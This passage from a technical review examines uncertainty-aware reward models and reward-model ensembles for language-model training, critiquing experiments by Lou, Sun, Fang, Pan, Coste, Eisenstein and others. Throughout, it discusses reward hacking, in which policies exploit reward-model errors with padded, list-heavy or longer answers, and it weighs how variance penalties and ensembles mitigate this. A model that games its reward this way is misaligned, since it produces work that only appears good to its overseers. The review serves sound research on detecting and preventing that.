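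### What the variance head does to accuracy

Lou and colleagues compared both losses with a deterministic head, which outputs scores but no variance. They started from two existing 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-RM and FsfairX-RM, and trained each version for one epoch on HelpSteer2. The table gives the scores on RewardBench.

| Version | Starting from Skywork-RM | Starting from FsfairX-RM |
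|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Deterministic head | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| Likelihood training | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |
| Sampled regression | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |

Likelihood training scored 0.3 points lower than the deterministic head in one case and 0.7 points lower in the other. The first difference is about as large as the reported spreads and the second is roughly twice as large, so likelihood training probably did a little harm. This fits the earlier estimate that inverse-variance weighting does limited damage on a five-point rating scale, at least when the backbone has already learned to score answers.

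Lou and colleagues cite URM's lead over other reward models that rate several qualities, including one with 340 billion parameters, as evidence for modelling preferences as distributions. But the version of URM with that lead uses sampled regression, and its distributions have nearly zero width. Its expected gradient on the mean is the same as that of squared error, so something else must explain its gain over the deterministic head. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random draws make the model more robust, which is plausible because noise during training often works as regularization.

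Another possible source is weight averaging. For the regression version, Lou and colleagues average the weights of two models trained from different random seeds. Averaging improved the regression version considerably and the deterministic version slightly, but it made the likelihood version worse, so they did not use it for that version. If the table compares an averaged regression model with single models of the other two kinds, part of the 0.9 and 1.6 points comes from averaging rather than from the loss.

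Because HelpSteer2 is unusually clean, they also expect likelihood training to do better on real-world data of uneven quality, but their experiments don't test this. A smaller problem is that the version built on Skywork-RM combines its ratings using weights learned from a dataset that overlaps with RewardBench. Without those weights, its four category scores average 92.6.

For models trained on votes, the effect on accuracy varies more. Fang and colleagues trained reward models with 1 billion parameters on four datasets, with and without a variance head. On RewardBench, the variance head raised accuracy from 44.7% to 48.1% for the model trained on MultiPref, but lowered it from 72.2% to 68.7% for the one trained on HelpSteer2. It also lowered accuracy for the models trained on the other two datasets, by 3.4 and 0.7 points. With 8 billion parameters, they used only MultiPref and HelpSteer2,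 and the variance head raised accuracy by 5.7 and 1.1 points. Two of the smaller models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so differences of a few points at that size may not mean much.

### Arithmetic, held-out pairs and unfamiliar subjects

Lou and colleagues tested whether the variance rises on unfamiliar answers by using multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 233 × 6124, reasoning that language models are poor at arithmetic. URM's predicted distributions were much wider for these than for ordinary conversations.

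The three examples in the paper's appendix are all correct answers to multiplication problems. Judges with a calculator would agree about them, so the label noise should be close to zero, and the large variance must come from something else. This is evidence for the third premise, that the variance rises on answers unlike the training data. It also shows a drawback of penalizing variance, which here would lower the scores of correct answers.

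But the comparison was easy. Lou and colleagues took the familiar examples from the training data and chose ones with consistent scores. The low variance on these examples could therefore reflect training on those exact answers or agreement among the judges, as well as familiarity. The sums are also very different from the conversations in HelpSteer2, whereas a policy trained against a reward model usually produces fluent answers with features that the reward model has learned to score highly.

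Lou and colleagues next took 2,000 held-out prompts, discarded those whose answers had a predicted variance above a threshold, and measured how often URM ranked the remaining pairs correctly. Accuracy rose as they lowered the threshold. Predicted variances that were only noise would not produce this pattern, so the head had learned something useful about new examples from the same source.

The variance head may have learned only where judges disagree. If judges split evenly over a pair, no reward model can match the recorded choice more than half the time, however accurately it predicts the average rating. Suppose 20% of pairs are split like this and the model gets 90% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is 82%. Removing the split pairs raises that to 90%, even though none of them were pairs the model had learned poorly.

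Besides the test with reversed votes described earlier, Sun and colleagues measured PURM's uncertainty on subjects missing from the training data, where a useful measure should give higher values.

But their uncertainty is the overlap between reward distributions, which can rise on an unfamiliar subject even if the variance head's output doesn't change. Kang and colleagues found that predictions for unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant, which brings the means closer together. With standard deviations of 1, two rewards that are 2 points apart have an overlap of 0.61, and two that are 0.5 apart have an overlap of 0.97. Testing the variance head would mean reporting the predicted standard deviations on their own.

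### Quantiles instead of a variance

A reward model can also predict quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. Lou and colleagues mention one such model, QRM, which appeared at about the same time as theirs. UARM, introduced in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds a correction on held-out data. Its reward is the predicted median, and its uncertainty is the width of an interval meant to contain 90% of ratings.

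The network learns the quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each point a rating is above the prediction and 0.1 for each point it is below, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings lie below the prediction. Unlike the Gaussian NLL, this loss can't fall below zero, and a rating's gradient doesn't depend on the predicted spread, so hard examples don't lose influence as their intervals widen. The pinball loss also doesn't assume that ratings are normally distributed. But a network that memorizes one rating per answer can still reach zero loss by placing every quantile on that rating.

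The correction on held-out data is a form of conformal prediction. Suppose the predicted quantiles divide the scale into 20 bins, each meant to hold 5% of an answer's ratings, and the developer has 999 held-out ratings.

1. For each held-out rating, count how many adjacent bins the interval needs before it contains the rating, always using the narrowest run of bins for a given count.
2. Sort the 999 counts and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 19.
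3. For every new answer, use the narrowest run of 19 adjacent bins as the interval.

If a new rating comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 900, so the interval contains the rating at least 90% of the time.

The argument requires the new answer and the held-out answers to be exchangeable, which means shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Optimization breaks this condition because the policy's later answers come from a different distribution. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during policy training may make the intervals less reliable.

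The guarantee also holds only on average over answers. If 1% of answers contain an exploit and none of their intervals contain the true rating, the intervals for the other 99% need to contain it only 90.9% of the time for the average to reach 90%. Pan and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about coverage for individual answers. It requires independent samples from one distribution, learned quantiles that approach the true ones, a growing calibration set and a distribution of ratings with a single peak. The last condition fails for an answer that half the judges rate 1 and half rate 5. Requiring the learned quantiles to approach the true ones assumes that most of the problem is already solved, since the worry was that the reward model is wrong about some answers.

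The proofs leave another condition implicit. The method widens an interval only by adding the model's own bins, so the interval can't extend beyond the outermost predicted quantiles. If a memorizing network predicts quantiles that all lie in a narrow band and a held-out rating falls outside it, adding bins can't make the interval cover that rating.

Even perfect intervals would measure the spread of ratings, not the error in the median, so they have the same limits as an ideal variance head.

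Pan and colleagues tested UARM on three datasets, starting from FsfairX-RM. They ranked test answers by predicted uncertainty, kept the least uncertain half and measured the squared error of the predicted rewards in that half.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
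| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM was best on all three datasets, though only by 2% on HelpSteer and 5% on UltraFeedback. A method can do well on this measure because its uncertainty identifies the answers with large errors or because its rewards are more accurate everywhere. Reporting the error on the full test set beside the error on the selected half would separate these effects. As in URM's filtering test, removing answers with noisy ratings lowers the error even if the uncertainty doesn't reflect gaps in what the model has learned.

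### Down-weighting an uncertain answer

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments include no policy training, and they leave broader tests to future work. Their proposed training rule is still worth examining because it uses uncertainty differently from methods that subtract it as a penalty.

The rule modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four answers to a request for a brief tip, whose average reward is 9. A good short answer scores 8 and gets an advantage of −0.15,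 while a padded answer full of bold type scores 20 and gets +1.66.

UARM turns each interval width into a noise variance n, subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to get a signal variance S, and uses

advantage = S/(S + n) × (reward − group average)/√S

Suppose the noise variance is 80 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the other three. The rewards have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is about 21, which leaves S at about 23. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.51, as intended. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.20. Its reward is still below the average, which the padded answer inflated, so training discourages it slightly more than before.

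The rule also can never reverse the sign of an advantage. Penalizing the reward can push an answer with an uncertain score below the average, so the policy learns to avoid it. Under UARM's rule, training still reinforces an overrated answer that scores above the average, but more weakly.

One very uncertain answer can prevent learning from the whole group. If the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the rewards, the rule sets S to a tiny positive number, and every advantage shrinks to nearly zero. In the example, this happens when the padded answer's noise variance passes about 173.

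Pan and colleagues make this more likely by the way they convert width to variance, which is to divide the full width by 1.645 and square the result. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the central 90% interval has a width of 3.29s, so the formula gives 4s², four times the true variance. Dividing half the width by 1.645 before squaring would give s². Because of the factor of four, a true standard deviation of about 6.6 for the padded answer is enough to silence the group.

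### The precedent from offline reinforcement learning

Penalizing a learned variance is an older idea than reward models for language. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of experience and can't try out its actions. Lou and colleagues point out that training against a reward model has the same difficulty. Even if developers collect new judgments between rounds, the reward model stays fixed within each round while the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

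MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, learns a model of the environment from recorded data and trains a policy inside that model. Several networks each predict a mean and a variance for what happens next. MOPO uses the largest of these variances as its measure of uncertainty and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. Lou and colleagues describe this measure as effective in offline reinforcement learning and adopt it as one of two measures for their group of three URMs. They list MOPO with several other offline methods, including MOReL from the same year, that use uncertainty to keep a policy close to its data.

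MOPO is an encouraging precedent, but it doesn't carry over directly to a single variance head on a reward model. Its networks learn from measured outcomes with a fixed unit, so they avoid the scale problem that affects votes. In a deterministic simulation, those outcomes contain no noise, so any variance the networks learn must reflect their own misfit. Human ratings, however, always contain disagreement, and with enough data a variance head learns mostly that disagreement.

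Taking the largest of several predicted variances also helps when one network happens to predict a small variance for an unfamiliar input. Suppose each network has a 50% chance of doing this, depending on its random starting weights. Three independent networks would all do it only 12.5% of the time. Reward models that start from the same pretrained backbone are less independent, so they get less protection, and a single variance head gets none.

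### Selecting and training with URM

Lou and colleagues ran three experiments with language models. In the first, they used URM to choose the best of several answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the win rate against reference answers rose with the number of samples. They describe no uncertainty penalty, so the result supports URM's learned mean but does not test its learned variance.

The second experiment used iterative direct preference optimization (DPO). In each round, the policy generated several answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and URM ranked them to form training pairs of a better and a worse answer. When Lou and colleagues trained on every pair, the policy did significantly worse and even degenerated. It did better when they kept only the half of the pairs with the lowest uncertainty, outperforming a policy trained with the recommended reward model, which its developers had matched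 closely to the starting policy.

This difference is striking, and it comes from a setting with a real mismatch between the reward model and the policy. But the experiment lacks a control that trains on a random half of the pairs. Filtering removes doubtful pairs but also halves the training per round, and less training alone could prevent some of the degeneration. Filtering also differs from penalizing the reward, because a discarded pair has no influence on the policy, whereas a penalized answer can become the worse member of a pair and teach the policy to avoid it.

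In the third experiment, Lou and colleagues trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and penalized answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave significantly higher win rates, with the highest at 50.

HelpSteer2 rates five qualities on five-point scales. Ratings on such a scale have a variance of at most 4, so the five variances add up to at most 20. If the PPO runs used the same sum in the original units, the threshold of 50 affected only answers whose predicted variance was larger than any disagreement among judges could produce. The useful signal would then be an extreme extrapolation by the variance head, and ordinary disagreement would go unpenalized. This would favour the third premise, and it suggests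 that a high threshold may work better than a penalty on every answer's variance.

The paper does not make fully clear whether answers above the threshold were penalized or discarded. It describes the method as a penalty, but two of its explanations sound more like discarding. It says that a threshold of 0 amounts to no training because no data fall below it, and it attributes the weaker results at 10 and 30 to the smaller number of useful answers. Discarding an overrated answer only stops training from reinforcing it, whereas penalizing it also trains the model to avoid it.

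### Training with PURM

Sun and colleagues give the clearest comparison over a PPO run. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% at step 640. With PURM and the overlap penalty, it peaked later and higher, at 54.7% at step 960.

A gap of this size is worth having if it holds up. If each win rate came from 500 independent comparisons, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 3 points. Choosing the highest of many measurements also overstates both methods' peaks, especially for the method with noisier or more frequent measurements. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would show how much the peaks vary. A developer who wants to stop at the peak needs fresh judgments to find it, because the reward model's scores keep rising past it.

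Penalizing the predicted standard deviation directly did worse than penalizing the overlap. This may be evidence against the simplest approach, subtracting the variance head's output from the reward, but the two penalties differ in scale as well as meaning. Overlap always lies between 0 and 1, so with the coefficient of 10 that Sun and colleagues used, its penalty can't exceed 10 points. Votes only weakly determine the scale of the learned standard deviations, so a fair comparison would tune each coefficient separately, using the same number of trial runs.

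The overlap penalty also changes with the means, as the earlier calculation of its effect on extreme scores showed, so success with the penalty doesn't establish that the variance head helped. Recomputing the overlaps with every standard deviation fixed at the same value would remove the influence of the learned variance while keeping that of the means. If the policy did equally well with these overlaps, the variance head would be unnecessary.

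### Training with anchors

Fang and colleagues tested their reward models, which learn from votes and two coarse labels per answer, on a policy with 1 billion parameters. The reward models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on MultiPref. UltraRM, a "gold" reward model with 13 billion parameters, scored the results on 500 held-out prompts in place of human judges.

In the first experiment, each reward model chose the best of up to 64 answers per prompt. The models with anchors chose better answers than every model without them. The second experiment varied how the reward used the learned standard deviation, by replacing the mean with different percentiles of the predicted distribution. Using lower percentiles led to the selection of answers with higher gold scores.

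This is the cleanest evidence that a learned variance can improve selection. Only the weight on σ changed, with the reward model and candidate answers held fixed, so neither better training labels nor a more accurate mean can explain the improvement. The result also agrees with the theory for best-of-N, where a variance that is well calibrated on the starting policy remains relevant. However, the optimization pressure was modest, since choosing the best of 64 shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of about 3.2 under the standard formula.

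For the PPO experiment, Fang and colleagues trained policies on 20,000 prompts, in a little over 300 batches of 64. The policies trained with anchor-guided reward models kept stable, high gold scores. Policies deteriorated quickly when trained with the model that had a variance head but no anchors, or with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. Those two models had performed about as well in best-of-N as a Bradley-Terry model trained on the shares of votes, so success at best-of-N didn't predict success in reinforcement learning.

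These PPO runs are weaker evidence about the variance penalty. Fang and colleagues describe using the lower percentiles only for best-of-N, so the PPO comparison appears to use the predicted means. The anchors also came from more accurate models, which could have improved those means directly. The comparison does show that adding a variance head to a model trained on votes gives no protection by itself. Running PPO with the same anchor-guided model at several percentiles would extend the best-of-N test to a changing policy.

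### Variances inside a mixture

PRISM, the mixture model of Zhou and colleagues, uses its variances mainly while the reward model is learning. It attaches several pairs of mean and variance heads to a frozen backbone with 3 billion parameters. For each head, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is approximately the Bradley-Terry formula applied to

(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ₁² + σ₂²))

If a head predicts variances that sum to 20, the denominator is about 3, and an evenly matched pair produces a gradient on the head's means about a third as large as it would with no variance. Zhou and colleagues want this effect because it lets each head specialize in the preferences it can explain. The same kind of weighting left hard examples badly fitted in regression, but here another head may learn the preferences that the first fits poorly, and the frozen backbone keeps the variance gradient from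 changing the shared representation.

On HelpSteer2, PRISM's average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 76.3% for a single Bradley-Terry model. But PRISM also received extra information about the context of each judgment. MiCRo, a competing mixture model that received the same kind of information, scored 78.3%. On the RPR dataset, PRISM scored 83.2% and MiCRo 82.2%. The variance heads account for at most part of PRISM's lead of about one point over MiCRo.

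Zhou and colleagues also trained policies with rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria. They report that policies trained on ordinary scalar rewards often peaked early and then collapsed, while PRISM gave more robust results. PRISM also has several heads and routes between them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its variances. PRISM keeps each predicted standard deviation between a fixed minimum and maximum. The minimum prevents the variance from collapsing completely, but the maximum limits how much an answer's uncertainty can count, however far the answer is from the training data.

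### Judges, controls and the missing measurement

All of this work uses reward models of modest size. URM has 8 billion parameters, and the policy experiments by Fang and colleagues use a 3-billion-parameter reward model with a policy a third as large. Larger backbones might represent unfamiliar answers better, but stronger policies might find errors in the reward model that a small policy can't find.

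Repeated runs matter most for policy training, but they are scarce there. Lou and colleagues report the spread in their reward models' accuracy, and Fang and colleagues used 20 random seeds in their simulation, but neither paper describes repeating the policy training. Reinforcement learning can vary a lot between seeds, and the molecular experiments showed that a variance head's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can too. A developer deploying one trained head needs to know how often it fails, and neither a single run nor an average over successful runs would show this.

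The judges are also models. Lou and colleagues used a version of GPT-4, showed it each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first answer, and instructed it to ignore length. Fang and colleagues used a gold reward model, which makes frequent measurement practical. If such a judge has the same flaw as the reward model, such as overrating a confident tone, an answer that exploits the flaw counts as an improvement. Human ratings of a small sample from each policy would show whether the measured gains are real.

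A better control for the penalty would be to shuffle the predicted variances among the answers to each prompt. The shuffled penalty has the same average and spread but no connection to the individual answers, so any advantage of the real penalty must come from information in the variance. A second control could replace the variance with answer length, since longer answers have more room for errors and a variance head may have learned little more than that relationship.

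In their policy experiments, neither Lou and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues track the predicted variance against the reward model's true error as training proceeds. A higher win rate can't show that the two match, because a variance penalty may improve a policy by slowing its training, favouring short answers or removing a few absurd outputs, even if the penalty ranks ordinary high-scoring answers no better than chance.

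Fang and colleagues' setup would need little change to provide the measurement. They already evaluate the policy every 50 steps and score its answers with the gold model. Gold and predicted rewards use different scales, so one would first fit a straight line that converts gold rewards to the predicted scale, using answers from the starting policy, and then keep that line fixed. At each later checkpoint, the predicted reward minus the converted gold reward estimates the signed error. Plotting this error against the predicted variance for the several highest-scoring answers to each prompt would show whether the penalty still falls on overrated answers, and when in training it stops doing so.

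## Ensembles of reward models compared

A variance penalty should depend on how likely the mean reward is to be wrong, but a single variance head mostly learns how much judges' ratings vary. A more direct way to estimate that likelihood is to train several reward models, called the members of an ensemble, and compare their scores.

### What disagreement measures

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same preference data but differ in random choices, such as the starting weights of the reward head or the order of the training examples. Their scores for an answer end up close together when the data determine the score, and spread out when the score depends on those random choices. Where the scores spread out, more data on similar answers would bring them closer together, so the spread estimates epistemic uncertainty.

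Disagreement among ensemble members is therefore different from disagreement among judges. If half the judges rate a familiar kind of answer 1 and half rate it 5, an ideal variance head predicts a variance of 4. Members trained on plenty of such ratings all predict a mean of 3, so they barely disagree. An ensemble penalty would leave the Pell Grant answer's score nearly unchanged, but it could lower the score of a strange answer that every judge would reject, if the members score it differently.

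The estimate assumes that the members' scores scatter around the true score. If three members score an answer 3, 4 and 5, their spread is the same whether the true score is 4 or 1.

Members trained on comparisons also need a common zero point, because comparisons only determine the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose one member scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. A cautious rule that ranks each answer by its lowest score picks B, since the lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B. If the second member adds 10 to both its scores, the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and the same rule picks A. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero.

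### Three ways to combine the scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compare three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

1. The mean rule takes the average score.
2. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
3. The variance-penalized rule takes the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

An invented example with five members and λ = 0.5 shows how they differ.

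| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The mean rule picks A, and the other two pick B. The worst-case rule needs no λ, and it overrates an answer only if every member does. However, a mistakenly low score from just one member can make it reject a good answer.

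Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula and point out that the variance-penalized reward can fall below every member's score. With λ = 2, answer A gets −5, although no member scored it below −1. A variance estimated from a few scores is also imprecise. For k normally distributed scores, the relative error is √(2/(k − 1)), which is about 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. When the penalty is noisy, selection favours answers that happen to have small penalties, as the best-of-100 calculation showed.

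### The first experiments

Early evidence was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the copies on people's comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they dropped a random half of the comparisons and gave the other half double weight.

The ensemble was first used to decide which comparisons people should label. If disagreement among its members shows where the reward model lacks information, labeling the pairs they disagree on most should improve the model most. After 4,096 labels, this method was no better than picking pairs at random.

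Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained a new ensemble on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate its exact error on every pair. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. But they studied a single task with fixed pairs, and disagreement might be more informative on answers that an optimizer has selected.

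Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models in 2023. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The ensemble members, usually with 44 million parameters each, differed only in the random starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

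In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average single reward model's, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably lowered its final gold score.

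These results are strong, but random label errors are a favourable test for an ensemble. The errors have no pattern, so members can fit them in different ways. When people make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers regardless of content, every member can learn the same mistake.

### Different pretraining, and errors that remain

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test whether the problem was that ensemble members had similar backbones. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs, and built two kinds of five-member ensemble from them. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretrained model and differ only in the random seed of their reward training. Members of a pretraining ensemble each come from a different pretraining run.

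One experiment used best-of-N to choose summaries of Reddit posts with reward models of 3 billion parameters, and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble, with both ensembles using the mean rule. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell in many runs with single models or fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, they fell only when the members were the smallest size.

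The likely reason is that members from one pretraining run share most of their features, so they tend to make similar guesses about unfamiliar text. Changing the pretraining seed changes the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text, so the guesses vary more. As reinforcement learning continued, reward models agreed less about the policy's answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

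The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their rewards. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. When models were trained to write summaries factually consistent with their source, even pretraining ensembles helped little.

Some forms of reward hacking fooled every member of a pretraining ensemble:

- Helpful-assistant policies turned about half their answers into lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
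- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

A simple model shows how ensemble members can share the same error. Let t measure a summary's length, with nearly all training summaries between −1 and 1. Judges slightly prefer longer summaries, so each member learns a reward that rises linearly with t. Suppose the slopes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean reward is then t and the variance is 0.01t². At t = 3, far longer than nearly all training summaries, the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 is only 0.045 points. The penalized reward keeps rising until t = 100, and the worst-case reward rises without limit if every slope is positive. Disagreement grows on unfamiliar summaries, but far too slowly to stop the policy from writing much longer ones.

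### What disagreement cannot detect

Afrin and Shihab make the limit precise. In a simple version of their model, member j gives an answer the score

q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all members share, and uⱼ is the member's own error, independent of the others. Both kinds of error average zero over answers. With J members,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

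expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

The shared part, c, is the common-mode error. It affects the mean reward in full but cancels in the difference between any two members' scores, so disagreement between members does not measure it.

Suppose five members each have an error variance of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.6. Then Var(c) is 0.6 and Var(u) is 0.4. The mean's error variance is 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. The effective ensemble size, meaning the number of independent members that would do equally well, is

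J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5

where ρ is the correlation. Even infinitely many such members would be worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7 independent ones.

No analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error c. If every member scores an answer 6, the answer's true quality could be 6 with no shared error, or 2 with a shared error of 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or a checked solution.

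The same model may explain why the mean rule often does as well as the cautious ones. If the members' own errors are normal with the same variance for every answer, the members' sample variance is independent of the error in their mean. They then disagree more on some answers than on others only by chance, so penalizing disagreement adds noise. The penalty can help only if members are more reliable on some answers than on others.

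### How search increases the overstatement

Averaging members reduces the error that search can exploit. If an optimizer picks the answer with the highest mean score from K candidates, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement (the selected answer's score minus its true quality) is at most

b + √(2v log K)

Here b is any constant error for the whole prompt, and v bounds how widely the mean's error varies. For normal errors, v is their variance. The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most 2√(2v log K). This bound doesn't include b because a constant error doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

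The table applies this to the earlier best-of-100 example, in which quality and each member's error have variance 1 and b is 0.

| Reward | Variance of error | Winner's quality | Winner's overstatement | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.03 |
| Five members, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.93 | 1.32 | 2.50 |
| Five independent members | 0.2 | 2.29 | 0.46 | 1.36 |

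The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by only 41%. But the theorem assumes that very large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. That assumption can fail if the policy learns to produce answers that every ensemble member overrates.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured these quantities with five reward models from three model families, using a held-out reward model from a fourth family as the standard of quality. An ensemble of four members had an effective size of only about 1.5. Going from one member to four reduced the overstatement at K = 32 more than it reduced the loss of quality. For answers from one small language model, the overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 and the loss of quality from 1.80 to 1.62. For answers from another, the overstatement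 fell from 1.27 to 0.69 and the loss of quality from 1.72 to 1.45.

The audit tested only one combination of four models, so the improvement may partly reflect which models were included. The held-out model is also an imperfect standard. Random noise in its scores looks like an error shared by all members, which makes the effective size seem too small. Errors it shares with the members remain hidden, and this makes the effective size seem too large. Two standards with independent errors would remove the noise, but such standards are hard to find. Two held-out models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

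A second audit checked final answers to mathematics problems instead of relying on a learned standard. It compared all 31 combinations of the five models, and six selection rules, on 120 test problems with up to 32 attempts at each. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of problems with a correct selected answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

No rule clearly beat the mean. The mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, and the worst-case and variance-penalized rules each did so for 10.8%. About 37% of problems had at least one correct attempt, so every rule selected a wrong answer for most of the problems where a correct one was available. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, and 120 problems are too few to detect small differences between rules.

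### Variance-aware policy optimization

Disagreement can also control how far the policy moves. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) multiply the KL penalty on each answer by its reward variance. The policy maximizes

E[r − βσ² · log(π/π₀)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy:

log(π/π₀) = (r − βσ² − ν) / (βσ²)

where ν is a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer becomes more likely only if its penalized reward, r − βσ², exceeds ν. The division by βσ² then makes the policy change less on uncertain answers.

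For example, when β and ν are both 1, an answer with a reward of 3 becomes about 20 times as likely if its variance is 0.5, 1.4 times as likely at 1.5, and 0.7 times as likely at 3. The division also helps bad answers when their variance is high. With a reward of −3, an answer keeps about 10% of its original probability at a variance of 3, but only about 0.01% at 0.5.

Banerjee and colleagues give a simpler solution, with π proportional to π₀ · exp(r/(βσ²)). This formula can't be exact when variances differ, because adding a constant to every reward would change the policy it gives but not the policy that is best for the objective.

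One study used the scores of ten reward models with 2 billion parameters to train GPT-2, an early language model. It trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the weighted one, then judged them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The average reward was 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the weighted one, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. Training 80 policies with each penalty gives much better evidence about reliability than a single pair of runs would.

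The theory assumes that errors average zero and are independent between answers, so it does not cover a flaw that makes ensemble members overrate a whole class of answers. In the experiments with other policies, a language model gave each answer a range of scores, and the midpoint counted as the true score, so errors averaged zero by construction. Comparing the method with a larger constant KL coefficient would show how much of the benefit comes from the variances rather than from restraining the policy more overall.

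### A case where pessimism seemed to backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more cautious training led to more reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy by DPO with three strengths of the KL constraint, then optimized each resulting policy against the average score of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the constraint got stronger.

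The experiment uses a KL constraint for pessimism and doesn't test a variance penalty. The later training maximizes the ensemble's mean without subtracting disagreement. Its KL coefficient also rises with the first KL coefficient, so two settings change together. Three values in random order would be in increasing order one time in six.

The damage measure is a more serious problem. It divides the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and counts only positive differences. In the least constrained run, the difference reached about −3 million. That would happen if measured accuracy started at zero and later rose to about 36%, because the formula adds only about 0.0000001 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero. Any accuracy above zero later in that run would then make the difference negative, so the measure would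 not count the damage.

The proposed mechanism is also poorly supported. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a stronger constraint makes the policy's outputs less varied, but the derivation in their appendix shows the opposite, and the measured variety was almost the same in all three cases. The result is therefore poor evidence against penalizing ensemble disagreement.

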